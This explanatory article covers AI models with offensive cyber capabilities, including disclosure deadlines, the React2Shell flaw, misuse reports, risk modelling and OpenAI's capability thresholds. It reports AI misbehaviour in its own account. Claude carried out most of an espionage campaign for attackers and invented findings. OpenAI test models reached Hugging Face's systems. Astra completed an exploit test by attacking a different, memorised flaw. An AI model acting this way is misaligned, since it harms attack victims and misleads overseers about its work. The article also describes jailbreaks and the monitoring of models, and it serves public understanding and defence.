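# Cybersecurity risk classification and disclosure rules for AI models with offensive capabilities

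## Software flaws, exploits and the rules for disclosing them

Some AI models can find unknown flaws in software and write working attacks that exploit them. This ability is dual use because it helps people both repair systems and break into them. Developers and governments have responded by testing these models' abilities, limiting who may use them and setting rules for reporting the flaws they find. Many of those rules adapt older ones from computer security, where researchers and software companies have argued since at least the early 1990s about what to do with a flaw once someone finds it.

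A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone do what the system should forbid, such as reading another user's files or running programs on a stranger's server. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the people who could fix it do not know about, so they have had zero days to fix it. The word also covers an exploit for such a flaw. Security researchers call whoever makes the software the vendor, even when that is a volunteer who gives it away.

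### One flaw, from report to patch

React is a free library, begun at Facebook (now Meta), that many websites use to build their pages. On 29 November 2025 the researcher Lachlan Davidson reported a vulnerability, later known as React2Shell, in the part of React that runs on web servers. It let anyone who could send such a server a request run their own code on it without logging in. According to the timeline in React (2025), Meta's security staff confirmed the report the next day and the developers had a fix on 1 December. Over the next two days they worked privately with hosting companies, which put temporary protections in place. They released the fix on 3 December, along with an entry in CVE, the public catalogue that gives each known vulnerability a number, but held back the technical details so that users could update first.

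Four days from report to release is very fast, but researchers at Amazon's cloud division still saw exploitation within hours, according to SC Media's *React2Shell lands on CISA's KEV list*, which named two Chinese state-sponsored groups among the attackers. Davidson (2025), in *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)*, dated the first genuine public exploit to about 30 hours after the announcement and warned that many earlier ones did not work. The earliest attackers had therefore either developed their own exploit or were using ones that did not work.

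Nine days after the fix came out, ThaiCERT's *React2Shell Vulnerability Crisis Escalates* (2025) put the number of internet addresses at risk above 165,000, with over half still unpatched. Intruders had by then broken into more than 50 organisations. Decipher's *React2Shell Attacks Continue to Build* (2026) reported that the monitoring company GreyNoise had counted 8.1 million attack sessions by early January. Nobody has a good total for the break-ins. GreyNoise's figure counts attempts, and CyberScoop's *React2Shell vulnerability fallout spreads* pointed out that the company cannot see which ones succeed.

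An attacker could have exploited the flaw at every stage. Before 29 November, anyone else who had found it held a zero-day, and no defender would have known to look for it. Between the report and the fix, a leak or a second discovery could have led to the same damage. The patch then showed which code the developers had changed, and a skilled reader can work back from that change to the flaw. After that, an attacker needs only victims who have not updated.

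This last interval is the patch gap. Willis (2025), of Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, used the term "upstream patch gap" for an earlier delay, when a supplier has a fix but the makers of products built on its code have not yet adopted it. React2Shell had a version of this problem. Next.js, a popular framework, ships with its own copy of React, so many tools that check a project's components did not flag Next.js as vulnerable. For that reason, the flaw got a second CVE number.

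### How severity is scored

React's developers rated the flaw 10.0, the highest score in the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). FIRST, a non-profit association of incident-response teams, maintains the system. The scorer answers a fixed set of questions about the flaw itself: whether an attacker can reach it over a network, how hard the attack is, whether it requires an account or some action by a user, and how far a successful attack would compromise the secrecy, integrity and availability of the affected system. A formula turns the answers into a Base score from 0 to 10. In the current version, CVSS 4.0, scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high and 9.0 to 10.0 critical.

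Other groups of questions cover what the Base score leaves out. Threat metrics describe outside events that change over time, such as the appearance of an exploit, and Environmental metrics describe how much the flaw matters to a particular organisation. People rarely fill them in. The US government's National Vulnerability Database supplies only Base values, according to its *Vulnerability Metrics*, and the security company Rapid7 (2023) observed that completing the others takes time and money that organisations might prefer to spend elsewhere. The score reported in headlines is therefore usually the Base score.

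The National Vulnerability Database states that CVSS is "not a measure of risk". A flaw can score 9.8 but exist only in a program that a few hundred people run behind a firewall, where criminals have little reason to look. Users may install the patch before anyone writes a reliable exploit. Some flaws score 10.0 only because the vendor announced them without details and the database's staff assumed the worst. React2Shell drew so many attacks because it had a top score and affected a huge number of servers that anyone could reach.

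### Full disclosure, secrecy and the compromise

In 1993 Scott Chasin founded Bugtraq, a mailing list that published vulnerabilities whether or not the vendor had responded. This practice became known as full disclosure. Chasin started the list partly out of frustration with CERT/CC, the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University that collected reports of flaws.

The best-known defence of full disclosure is the cryptographer Bruce Schneier's 2007 essay *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'*. Schneier argued that secrecy makes sense only if attackers cannot find flaws on their own and if companies will spend money to fix flaws that nobody knows about. He thought both assumptions were false, the second because a vulnerability hurts users far more than the company, which treats it mainly as a public relations problem. In his account, companies ignored private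 reports, called flaws "theoretical" when researchers announced them without details, and sometimes threatened to sue. They began to fix flaws when researchers published the full details. Schneier accepted that giving a vendor a head start was a good idea, but only as long as publication remained a credible threat.

Culp (2001), Microsoft's security response manager, had argued the opposite in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, after a year of destructive computer worms. He wrote that every one of the worms used a vulnerability for which someone had published step-by-step instructions, and that some reused the published file names and code. He argued that administrators gain nothing from such instructions, since they can install a patch without knowing how the attack works. He also argued that the instructions don't frighten people into patching, since fixes had been out for as much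 as a year when some of the worms struck. He wanted researchers to tell the vendor, wait for the patch, and then publish what the flaw affects and how to protect against it, but not the exploit.

The two arguments can both be right, because Culp's evidence concerns users who fail to install existing patches, while Schneier's concerns vendors who never write one. If so, it makes sense to threaten publication before a patch exists and to limit exploit details after it is released. Coordinated disclosure roughly follows this approach. The finder reports the vulnerability privately to the maintainer and publishes it after a repair or a deadline.

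CERT/CC had already adopted such a rule in October 2000, when it announced on Bugtraq that it would publish vulnerabilities 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch was available (CERT/CC, 2000). In Government Technology, the security trainer Alan Paller objected that "the bad guys don't need 45 days", though he acknowledged that CERT/CC could hardly satisfy both sides.

CERT/CC still uses a 45-day disclosure deadline. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* argues that a shorter deadline would not produce patches sooner, because large organisations already find 45 days hard to meet. It adds that keeping quiet until a fix exists would be worse, because finders who see no responsible channel often publish on their own to force the vendor to act. CERT/CC discloses sooner when attackers are already using a flaw, and later when the fix requires changing a technical standard or the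 core of an operating system.

### The deadlines in use

The best figures on whether deadlines work come from Project Zero, which for years gave vendors 90 days and granted only 10 extensions in 2,103 cases (Google Project Zero, 2019). One vendor's response became 40% faster over seven years, and another doubled the regularity of its security updates. These are the team's own figures about its own policy, with no comparison group, but they are consistent with Schneier's view of what motivates vendors.

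From 2021, Project Zero gave users an extra 30 days to install a patch before it published details of the flaw. It dropped that allowance on 13 November 2026. Silvanovich (2026) wrote in *Policy and Disclosure* that AI models have made it more likely that several parties find the same bug, and have cut the time an attacker needs to turn a patch into an exploit to nearly nothing. Project Zero now publishes details a fixed number of days after the report, whether or not the vendor has fixed the flaw. A vendor that ships its fix on day 89 now has one day before the details appear, instead of the 30 it had under the old rule. The limit will fall in steps because vendors warned that a sudden cut would expose users to unfixed flaws, pull effort away from worse bugs that had no deadline, and lead some companies to stop trying.

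Three days later Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, shortened its own time limits for similar reasons. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reported that other finders were increasingly rediscovering the same flaws. The security company VulnCheck allows more time than either, but its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* counts a published patch as disclosure and gives vendors no extensions.

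| Organisation | Days from report to publication | If attackers already use the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 | Likely to publish sooner |
| Project Zero | 90; 60 from 2 February 2027; 30 from 3 January 2028 | Separate Google policy applies |
| Anthropic | 90; for reports from 1 January 2027, 30 if high or critical and 45 otherwise | 7 |
| VulnCheck | 120 | 7 |

Project Zero and Anthropic agree on the trend but disagree on two points. Anthropic sets its deadline by severity. Silvanovich rejects this because severity determines how much harm a flaw can do, not whether an attacker will find it. Anthropic will also still wait 30 days after a patch before sharing full technical details, which Silvanovich thinks gives users a false sense of secrecy. The React2Shell case supports her view on the second point, since a working exploit was public in little more than a day even though the developers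 had withheld the details.

The international standard for vulnerability disclosure, ISO/IEC 29147, does not set a number of days for disclosure. The standard, published as ISO's *Information technology — Security techniques — Vulnerability disclosure* (2018), is voluntary and addresses vendors. It asks them to be able to receive reports and to publish advisories that tell users about a flaw and its remedy. A vendor's disclosure policy must give a preferred contact method and should cover matters such as secure communication and recognition for finders. A disclosure timeline is optional. One reason for this flexibility, given in the introduction reprinted in BSI's *Information technology* (2020), is that there are too many reports, with too little consistent information about them, for one fixed process to suit every case. ISO confirmed the standard in 2024 and now lists it for revision.

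### From flaws to models

The disclosure debate reached AI in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a passage of text in a plausible style. OpenAI released only a small version at first because it feared that people would use the full 1.5-billion-parameter model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It cited cybersecurity's debates over responsible publication as a precedent. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. Critics thought the danger was exaggerated and complained that outside researchers could not check it. In August, two Brown University graduates put their own replica of the full model online. By November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, which could mean either that the delay had helped or that the model had never been dangerous.

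Some of the older thinking about disclosing software flaws applies well to AI models. A developer whose model finds vulnerabilities can let defenders use it first, much as a researcher lets a vendor see a bug first. Schneier's doubt about secrecy also applies, because another laboratory can train an equally capable model, just as another researcher can find the same bug.

A maintainer can usually patch a software vulnerability, and the exploit then fails against users who install the patch. There is no equivalent fix for a model's skill at finding vulnerabilities. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can at least limit misuse with safeguards such as trained refusals and monitoring, close accounts, or switch the model off. It loses all of these options with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. People who have copies can train the refusals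 away, and nobody can recall those copies.

When defenders get early access to a model, they have to repair all the software it can attack, whereas an embargo on a single bug can end with one patch. The head start succeeds only if, by the time it ends, defenders have used the model to find and fix a large share of the flaws that attackers would otherwise find with it, and users have installed the fixes.

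### Four things that people grade

CVSS and OpenAI both use the labels "high" and "critical", CVSS for severity bands and OpenAI for levels of model capability, but the two scales are unrelated. It helps to distinguish between what a model can do, what a user asks of it, how someone bypasses its safeguards, and what flaws it finds.

A model's capability is what it can do in tests, usually with a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. Developers and governments compare the test results with capability thresholds, the levels at which their rules require stronger safeguards. The important quantity for risk is uplift, or what the model lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools already allow, and a high test score can overstate it.

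Requests need their own grade because the same model receives both harmless and dangerous ones. Many developers use a classifier, a separate AI system that screens requests and answers and blocks those it flags as dangerous. The wording of a request often isn't enough to show whether it is dangerous. A request for a React2Shell exploit might come from a bank testing its own servers or from a gang trying to break into them. Some developers therefore offer trusted access, which gives users whose identity and purpose they have checked fewer refusals or stronger models.

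A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A jailbreak that produces a single mild answer matters much less than one that gives access to everything the model can do, and there is now a severity scale for jailbreaks as well. The harm a jailbreak can do still depends on the model, since even a complete jailbreak of a weak model gives an attacker very little.

CVSS and the disclosure deadlines apply to the vulnerabilities a model finds in other people's software. Finding a critical vulnerability is poor evidence that the model has a critical capability. A modest model can find a vulnerability scored 10.0 in neglected code, while a much stronger one may search well-maintained code for days and find only minor bugs.

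## What attackers have done with AI models so far

The best-known attack in which an AI model carried out most of the steps is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and disclosed that November. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run programs, against roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of break-ins, but said the victims included major technology companies and government agencies. The intruders took login credentials, system settings and internal data, and Anthropic found signs that they handed their access to other teams for longer-term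 spying. The campaign had far fewer victims than the React2Shell attacks.

The case stood out because Claude, by Anthropic's estimate, carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work on its own. The operators chose the targets and approved the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen credentials, and the choice of which data to take. In one sequence Anthropic described, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes.

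The 80 to 90% figure is a rough estimate. Anthropic inferred it from the volume, pace and pattern of requests, which at the peak came several times a second, faster than anyone could type. That is good evidence of automation, but Anthropic did not say whether it was counting hours, requests or steps in the attack. The figure also seems to leave out the attackers' own work building the scaffold, which the campaign could not have run without.

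Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It reported credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. This obstacle may not last, since a stolen password is easy to test.

Claude's training to refuse harmful requests did not stop the group. Anthropic's monitoring detected the campaign because it went on for so long. Over the next ten days, staff traced the operation, banned accounts as they found them, and warned the authorities and some of the affected organisations. Anthropic then improved the classifiers it uses to spot cyber misuse.

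### The missing evidence

Anthropic published very little that an outsider could check. It named no victims and gave no grounds for blaming the Chinese state. It also left out technical indicators, such as internet addresses and malware fingerprints, which security companies often publish so that others can search their own records for the same intruder. Readers therefore have to trust Anthropic about the culprit, the number of break-ins and the model's share of the work. Anthropic also has some reason to make Claude sound powerful, because it sells the model and used the report to argue that the same abilities make it crucial for defence.

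On the other hand, Anthropic had little to gain from admitting that spies had got past its safeguards, or that Claude had invented results for them. Anthropic said in its report that it had shared information with authorities, industry partners and affected organisations, which is the closest the report comes to a reply. The public still can't check the account, although those recipients may have been able to check parts of it.

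Anthropic's next long report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), was more open. It listed indicators for several groups, and Microsoft had already described part of one of the campaigns in July. This makes it easier to believe that such campaigns happen, but it doesn't confirm the details of GTG-1002.

### Misuse in 2026

The September report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and it gives much more detail about what the attackers took. These are five of its cyber cases:

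| Who, according to Anthropic | Targets | Reported results |
|---|---|---|
| A Russian espionage operation that resembles the known group Midnight Blizzard | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe | Email from at least eight organisations; over 300,000 identity records from a North African government authority |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal extortion collective | Software providers, an airline, an energy company and others | Over a terabyte from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records |
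| A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 organisations | Student data from an education company; citizens' names and addresses from a government agency |
| A Russian-speaking criminal actor | Hotel-booking and financial platforms, then about 30 AI companies in four days | 26 gigabytes from one victim; an AI vendor's access keys |
| A single French-speaking hacktivist | European political parties, media and think tanks | About 140,000 records that included people's political opinions |

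Attackers repeatedly steal credentials, copy data in bulk, and then spy on the victims or extort them. A newer crime is stealing access to AI models. Attackers look for API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model, and then run attacks through the customer's account. The hacktivist worked for a month using only stolen keys. The Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and all of them failed.

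Most of the break-ins by the ShinyHunters affiliates began with stolen credentials, which the attackers could use without a new software flaw. Anthropic argued that commentators pay too much attention to AI writing exploits in bulk, because attackers gain more from using AI to work faster and against more targets at every stage of an attack. A developer's test of whether a model can find zero-days therefore measures only part of what these attackers used.

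In May, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a series from the company's threat intelligence group, described the first zero-day exploit that the group believes an attacker developed with AI. Criminals planned to use it against many targets at once, and Google may have prevented this by finding it first and alerting the vendor. The flaw let an intruder with a valid password skip the second login check in a popular administration tool. Google did not think the attackers had used its own model, Gemini. It inferred the use of AI partly from the style of the code, which contained textbook-like explanations and an invented CVSS score. The style is good evidence that a model wrote the exploit but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw. Google's only other evidence that a model found it was that language models are good at spotting this kind of flaw, a mistake in the program's logic.

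The hacktivist in Anthropic's report got further, using Claude that spring to develop an exploit for an undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, and breaking into at least four sites with it. The Chinese-speaking group ran a research programme that produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month. Anthropic called them possible because flaws suspected by a model always need checking, though the group confirmed several others in its own laboratory.

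Attackers have also moved quickly from asking models questions to letting them act. In February 2026, Google said attackers were only beginning to show interest in building AI agents. By September, it had found a case in which a criminal used a team of agents to build and launch a large credential-theft operation in under six hours, according to CyberInsider. The November edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that attackers increasingly deploy autonomous systems of several agents.

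Most misuse is more ordinary than these cases suggest. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* quotes Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, as saying it is safe to assume that all attackers now use AI in some way. But in May Google found that attackers, like everyone else, most often used it for research and troubleshooting. Google also found that attempts to use Gemini for influence campaigns had produced no breakthrough.

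Anthropic found a different pattern in 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds had used AI to make attack tools such as malware, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because a hacker who asks how a mail server works looks like any other user and is much less likely to be banned than one who asks for malware.

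### Who gained most, and how much harm they did

Anthropic says small and less skilled attackers gained most from AI. CyberScoop summed up the September report as showing that AI had removed state hackers' skill advantage over lone criminals. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) reports that Google drew a similar conclusion that month. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier case that fits this view. In 2025 a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month, demanding up to $500,000. Drawing on reports from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the paper concludes that a complex attack no longer implies a sophisticated attacker.

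Some of the "less skilled" attackers did have technical skills. The hacktivist wrote a custom scanner, and one of the Chinese students had interned at a security company. Anthropic concluded from its 832 accounts that orchestration, the ability to set up a system in which models carry out many steps in a row, now separates dangerous users from the rest. People who know enough to run a scaffold but could never have hired a team may therefore gain the most. That group will probably grow, because anyone can now download scaffolds built for attacks.

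The worst harm in these cases is large-scale theft. Millions of stolen card records, or a list of people's political opinions, can do lasting damage to the people concerned. None of the cases involved a known death, a blackout or the long-term loss of an essential service. The closest case was at the energy company, where the intruders claimed they could control the current in customers' electric-car chargers. The Russian-speaking criminal asked $1.5 million to $2.5 million for one victim's data, but nobody has published a total for what victims lost.

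It is also unclear how much of the harm is due to AI. ShinyHunters and Midnight Blizzard were stealing data before they had capable models. Anthropic tries to judge uplift by the speed, scale and depth of an attack, but it cannot observe the same attackers working without AI.

### What developers can see

A developer's usage records cover only its own models. Anthropic acknowledged this in its GTG-1002 report, but suggested that the case probably reflected how attackers use other leading models too. That is plausible, but Claude's usage records cannot establish it. Google also has evidence from beyond its own models because its subsidiary Mandiant investigates break-ins at other companies, which is how Google could describe an exploit that it thought attackers had made with another developer's model.

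Developers cannot monitor an open-weight model running on an attacker's own computer. Attackers who expect a ban have good reason to use such a model, so developers' reports may miss the most careful attackers. Stolen API keys cause a similar problem because the requests appear to come from a legitimate customer.

Developers also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic described its September cases as the most notable and novel it had found. The 832 accounts are only those for which it had enough detail, according to GovTech Review's *Anthropic study reports on AI use in cyber attacks* (2026). Readers also can't tell whether a rise in reported cases reflects more misuse or better detection.

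Anthropic found malicious cyber use of its weaker models, but none of its strongest, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. The safeguards on the stronger models may have worked, or attackers may have misused those models without Anthropic noticing. Either way, the cases provide little evidence of what an attacker could do with the best models available.

### Estimating the harm in numbers

Since case reports cannot give a total, some researchers have tried to build one from its parts. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a method for doing so at the research organisation SaferAI. For one type of attack, they multiply four factors:

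*expected yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success*

They estimate each factor first for a world without useful AI, then for one in which attackers have a model of a given ability. The difference between the two estimates is the uplift. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

| | Without AI | With AI | Increase |
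|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 | 1.2 times |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 30 | 1.5 times |
| Chance of success | 5% | 8% | 1.6 times |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $250,000 | 1.25 times |
| Expected yearly harm | $20 million | $72 million | 3.6 times |

The harm more than triples because the increases multiply, even though no factor rises by more than 60%. A test that measured only the chance of success would miss more than half of the change.

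An attacker has to complete every step, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances for each step. Suppose an attack has three steps with chances of 50%, 40% and 25%, each assuming the previous step worked. The overall chance is then 5%. If AI helps only with the last step and raises its chance to 40%, the overall chance becomes 8%. Help with a step that attackers already complete almost every time would change very little, which is why the method involves looking for bottlenecks.

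Attackers don't publish their failures, so most of these numbers have to come from expert judgement. The researchers ask experts what each factor would be if a model could solve every task up to a certain difficulty in a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. Each expert gives a best guess and a plausible range. A computer then repeatedly draws a random value from each factor's range and multiplies the values, which produces a spread of possible totals. To check their reviewing process, Murray and colleagues secretly changed three of twelve probabilities before sending them to a reviewer. The reviewer objected to all three changes, which is encouraging, although the check involved only one reviewer.

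The companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to nine scenarios, from an amateur sending fraudulent emails to a leading state stealing weapons designs. It estimated that the AI of October 2025 increased the expected harm in seven of them, with the largest increase in the amateur's email fraud. Otherwise, the study found no consistent tendency for AI to help weak attackers more than strong ones, which is somewhat at odds with the threat reports. No single factor drove the results across the scenarios. The estimates were higher still for a hypothetical model that could reliably solve every task in the study's two benchmarks.

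Expected harm fell in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The espionage result seems odd given that GTG-1002 was active the same autumn. It rested partly on the expectation that AI tools would mislead and hinder skilled attackers, and Claude's invented findings did cause GTG-1002 some trouble. But part of the fall was probably an artefact, because the estimates with AI covered a narrower range than the baseline and left out some rare, very costly outcomes, which lowered the average.

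Those estimates came from a language model. The researchers approached 43 human experts, nine of whom worked on one scenario, a ransomware gang attacking small and medium-sized companies. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts. The model also estimated the ransomware scenario. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimate of the increase in total harm was in places more than ten times larger than the model's. Because the gap is so wide, the direction of a result is more reliable than its size, and Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

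Two of the study's assumptions raise its estimates. It assumes no new defences, although defenders can use AI too, and it assumes that every attacker has full use of the model, with no safeguards. The researchers suggest that later versions could account for safeguards by multiplying by the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access. In the invented example, AI adds $52 million a year. If safeguards kept the model from half of otherwise similar attackers, AI would add about $26 million.

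A developer or government could use a calculation like this to set a limit on expected harm, much as US aviation rules require catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. AI developers use capability thresholds instead. Jackson and colleagues reviewed these thresholds and found that many were only weakly connected to evidence about real attacks. They propose models that researchers can update as new incidents are reported, but Murray and colleagues consider reports of AI incidents still too scarce for robust quantitative analysis.

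## OpenAI's capability thresholds, from High to Critical

OpenAI has published capability thresholds for its models since December 2023. On 1 September 2026 it announced that a model called Astra had reached the higher of its two thresholds for cybersecurity, and two days later it released the model to the public.

OpenAI sets the thresholds in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. The framework addresses only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The data thefts that Anthropic and Google have reported fall far below that level of harm.

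### The two definitions

A model has High cyber capability if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It could do so by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", meaning systems that are fairly well defended, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities", meaning those that real attackers would find useful.

A model is Critical if, with tools but without human help, it can find zero-days and write working exploits for them, "of all severity levels" and in "many hardened real-world critical systems". It is also Critical if, given only a broad goal, it can work out a new way to attack "hardened targets" and carry out the whole attack itself. OpenAI reasons that a High model would multiply familiar kinds of attacks, while a Critical model would create a threat with no ready precedent.

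OpenAI did not say how many systems count as "many" or how well defended a target must be to count as "hardened". Most of the later arguments about its ratings depend on what words like these mean.

| Level | Duties during development | Duties before release |
|---|---|---|
| High | Protect the model from theft and tampering; before large-scale use inside the company, add safeguards against misaligned behaviour (the model acting against its developers' intentions) | Have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of misuse |
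| Critical | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard; keep the risk sufficiently low while work continues | Have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm |

The framework lists the security practices for High models over two pages but has no such list for Critical models. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had any.

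To rate a model, OpenAI first runs automated tests. Reaching a preset score suggests that the model may have crossed a threshold, and experts can then investigate further. OpenAI treats every result as a lower bound on the model's capability, since someone with a better scaffold might get more out of it. An internal Safety Advisory Group weighs the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can do so without the group. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

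### The first High model

In December 2025, OpenAI warned that its models were close to the High threshold. *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reported their scores on capture-the-flag challenges, practice exercises in which the player breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. GPT-5 scored 27% in August, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. Part of the increase may come from comparing a general model with one built for programming, but three months is still a very short time for such a large increase.

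OpenAI rated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High but expected its models to cross that threshold soon. It then began planning as though each new model could reach High. GPT-5.2-Codex was also below High, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card*.

The December post described High differently from the framework. Under its description, a model is High if it could develop working zero-day exploits that work remotely against well-defended systems, or meaningfully help with stealthy intrusions into companies and industrial sites. The zero-day criterion sounds more like Critical.

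GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released on 5 February 2026, was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. Some later accounts wrongly identify GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from mid-2026, as the first.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains the decision. OpenAI reviewed past cyber incidents that did severe harm and concluded that each had required skill at finding and exploiting flaws, the ability to carry out a whole attack, and consistency. It tested exploitation with professional capture-the-flag challenges, whole attacks with a simulated network called Cyber Range, and consistency with CVE-Bench, a set of real flaws in web applications. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass the preset score on all three.

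GPT-5.3-Codex did not pass every test by a wide margin. It only matched GPT-5.2-Codex on the capture-the-flag challenges, and it scored 90% on CVE-Bench, compared with 87% for GPT-5.2-Codex. A model had to pass all three tests to be High, but passing them did not prove that it was. OpenAI considered the tests too easy to settle the matter, partly because Cyber Range had no defenders who might notice an intruder and respond. It therefore wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model was High, but was treating it as High because it could not rule the possibility out. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was less careful, and Fortune (2026) quoted him calling it "our first model that hits 'high'".

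Within days the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that its framework requires for a High rating. Since January, California law had required large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported OpenAI's reply that it needed those safeguards only for a model that could also operate independently over long periods, which it called long-range autonomy, and that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. OpenAI also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and acknowledged that it had only proxies for long-range autonomy and no definitive test.

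The framework mostly favours the Midas Project's reading. Long-range autonomy appears in the column that explains the risk, but the column of required safeguards doesn't make it a condition. However, an appendix allows OpenAI to argue that a misaligned model would be safe because it cannot carry out harmful tasks on its own. If OpenAI had relied on the appendix, the dispute would have been about whether its proxy tests were good enough, which seems a better question than what "in conjunction with" means in a table.

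### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

In July 2026 two OpenAI models under test, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI disclosed the incident in the week of 20 July and paused some training for two weeks to strengthen its security.

Several critics thought these models had already met the definition of Critical. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*, asked OpenAI whether they had. OpenAI did not answer directly and promised a technical report. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, believed that the models met the definition on a plain reading. He conceded that the phrase "of all severity levels" was open to dispute, because it was unclear whether the incident had demonstrated sufficiently serious exploits. His case was stronger on February's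 argument, since at least one OpenAI model now clearly had long-range autonomy. OpenAI later called Astra the first model it had designated Critical, so it evidently never gave that label to either model in the incident.

Astra, a different model, had no part in the incident. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical. The company had concluded this the night before, after a few days of testing. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use in which the model could take actions, including during training. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing work on a model specifically because of its cyber abilities.

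OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) estimated that the monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. Automated systems read the model's reasoning and actions and alert staff when something looks dangerous. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

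OpenAI never stopped all work on Astra, although the framework uses the word "halt". Smaller training runs continued under the new controls. OpenAI paused larger runs, meant for future versions of Astra, for longer, and restarted a big one on 28 August, four days before it declared the model Critical. This may still comply with the framework, which requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified what a Critical standard would be. The framework doesn't require OpenAI to publish that standard. OpenAI published a summary of Astra's safeguards but kept the full report private, so it is hard for outsiders to tell when the duty to halt began or ended.

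OpenAI also did not finish the promised update to its framework in time for Astra. On 18 August it still described the update as future work, and in September it rated the model under the 2025 definitions.

### The evidence on Astra

The first evidence in OpenAI's 1 September announcement, *Path to Astra* (2026), is Astra's score on ExploitBench. This public benchmark contains 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. A model gets a description of each flaw and the patch for it, and has to build an exploit. It earns partial credit for progress and full credit if any of five attempts takes control of the program. Astra scored 100%, even at its lowest reasoning-effort setting.

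That result is weaker than it looks because the flaws were old enough for descriptions or exploits of them to have entered Astra's training data, a problem called contamination. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a clear example in which Astra could not build an exploit for the flaw it had been given, so it completed the task by exploiting another old flaw from its training data.

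OpenAI therefore assembled a private set of 20 high-severity V8 flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended. Astra succeeded 31.5% of the time, compared with 5.5% for GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model that OpenAI released later in September and rated High. The fall from 100% to 31.5% exaggerates the effect of contamination, because OpenAI appears to count only complete exploits in the newer set. During this test, Astra also found and used two zero-days unprompted, and OpenAI was reporting them to the maintainers.

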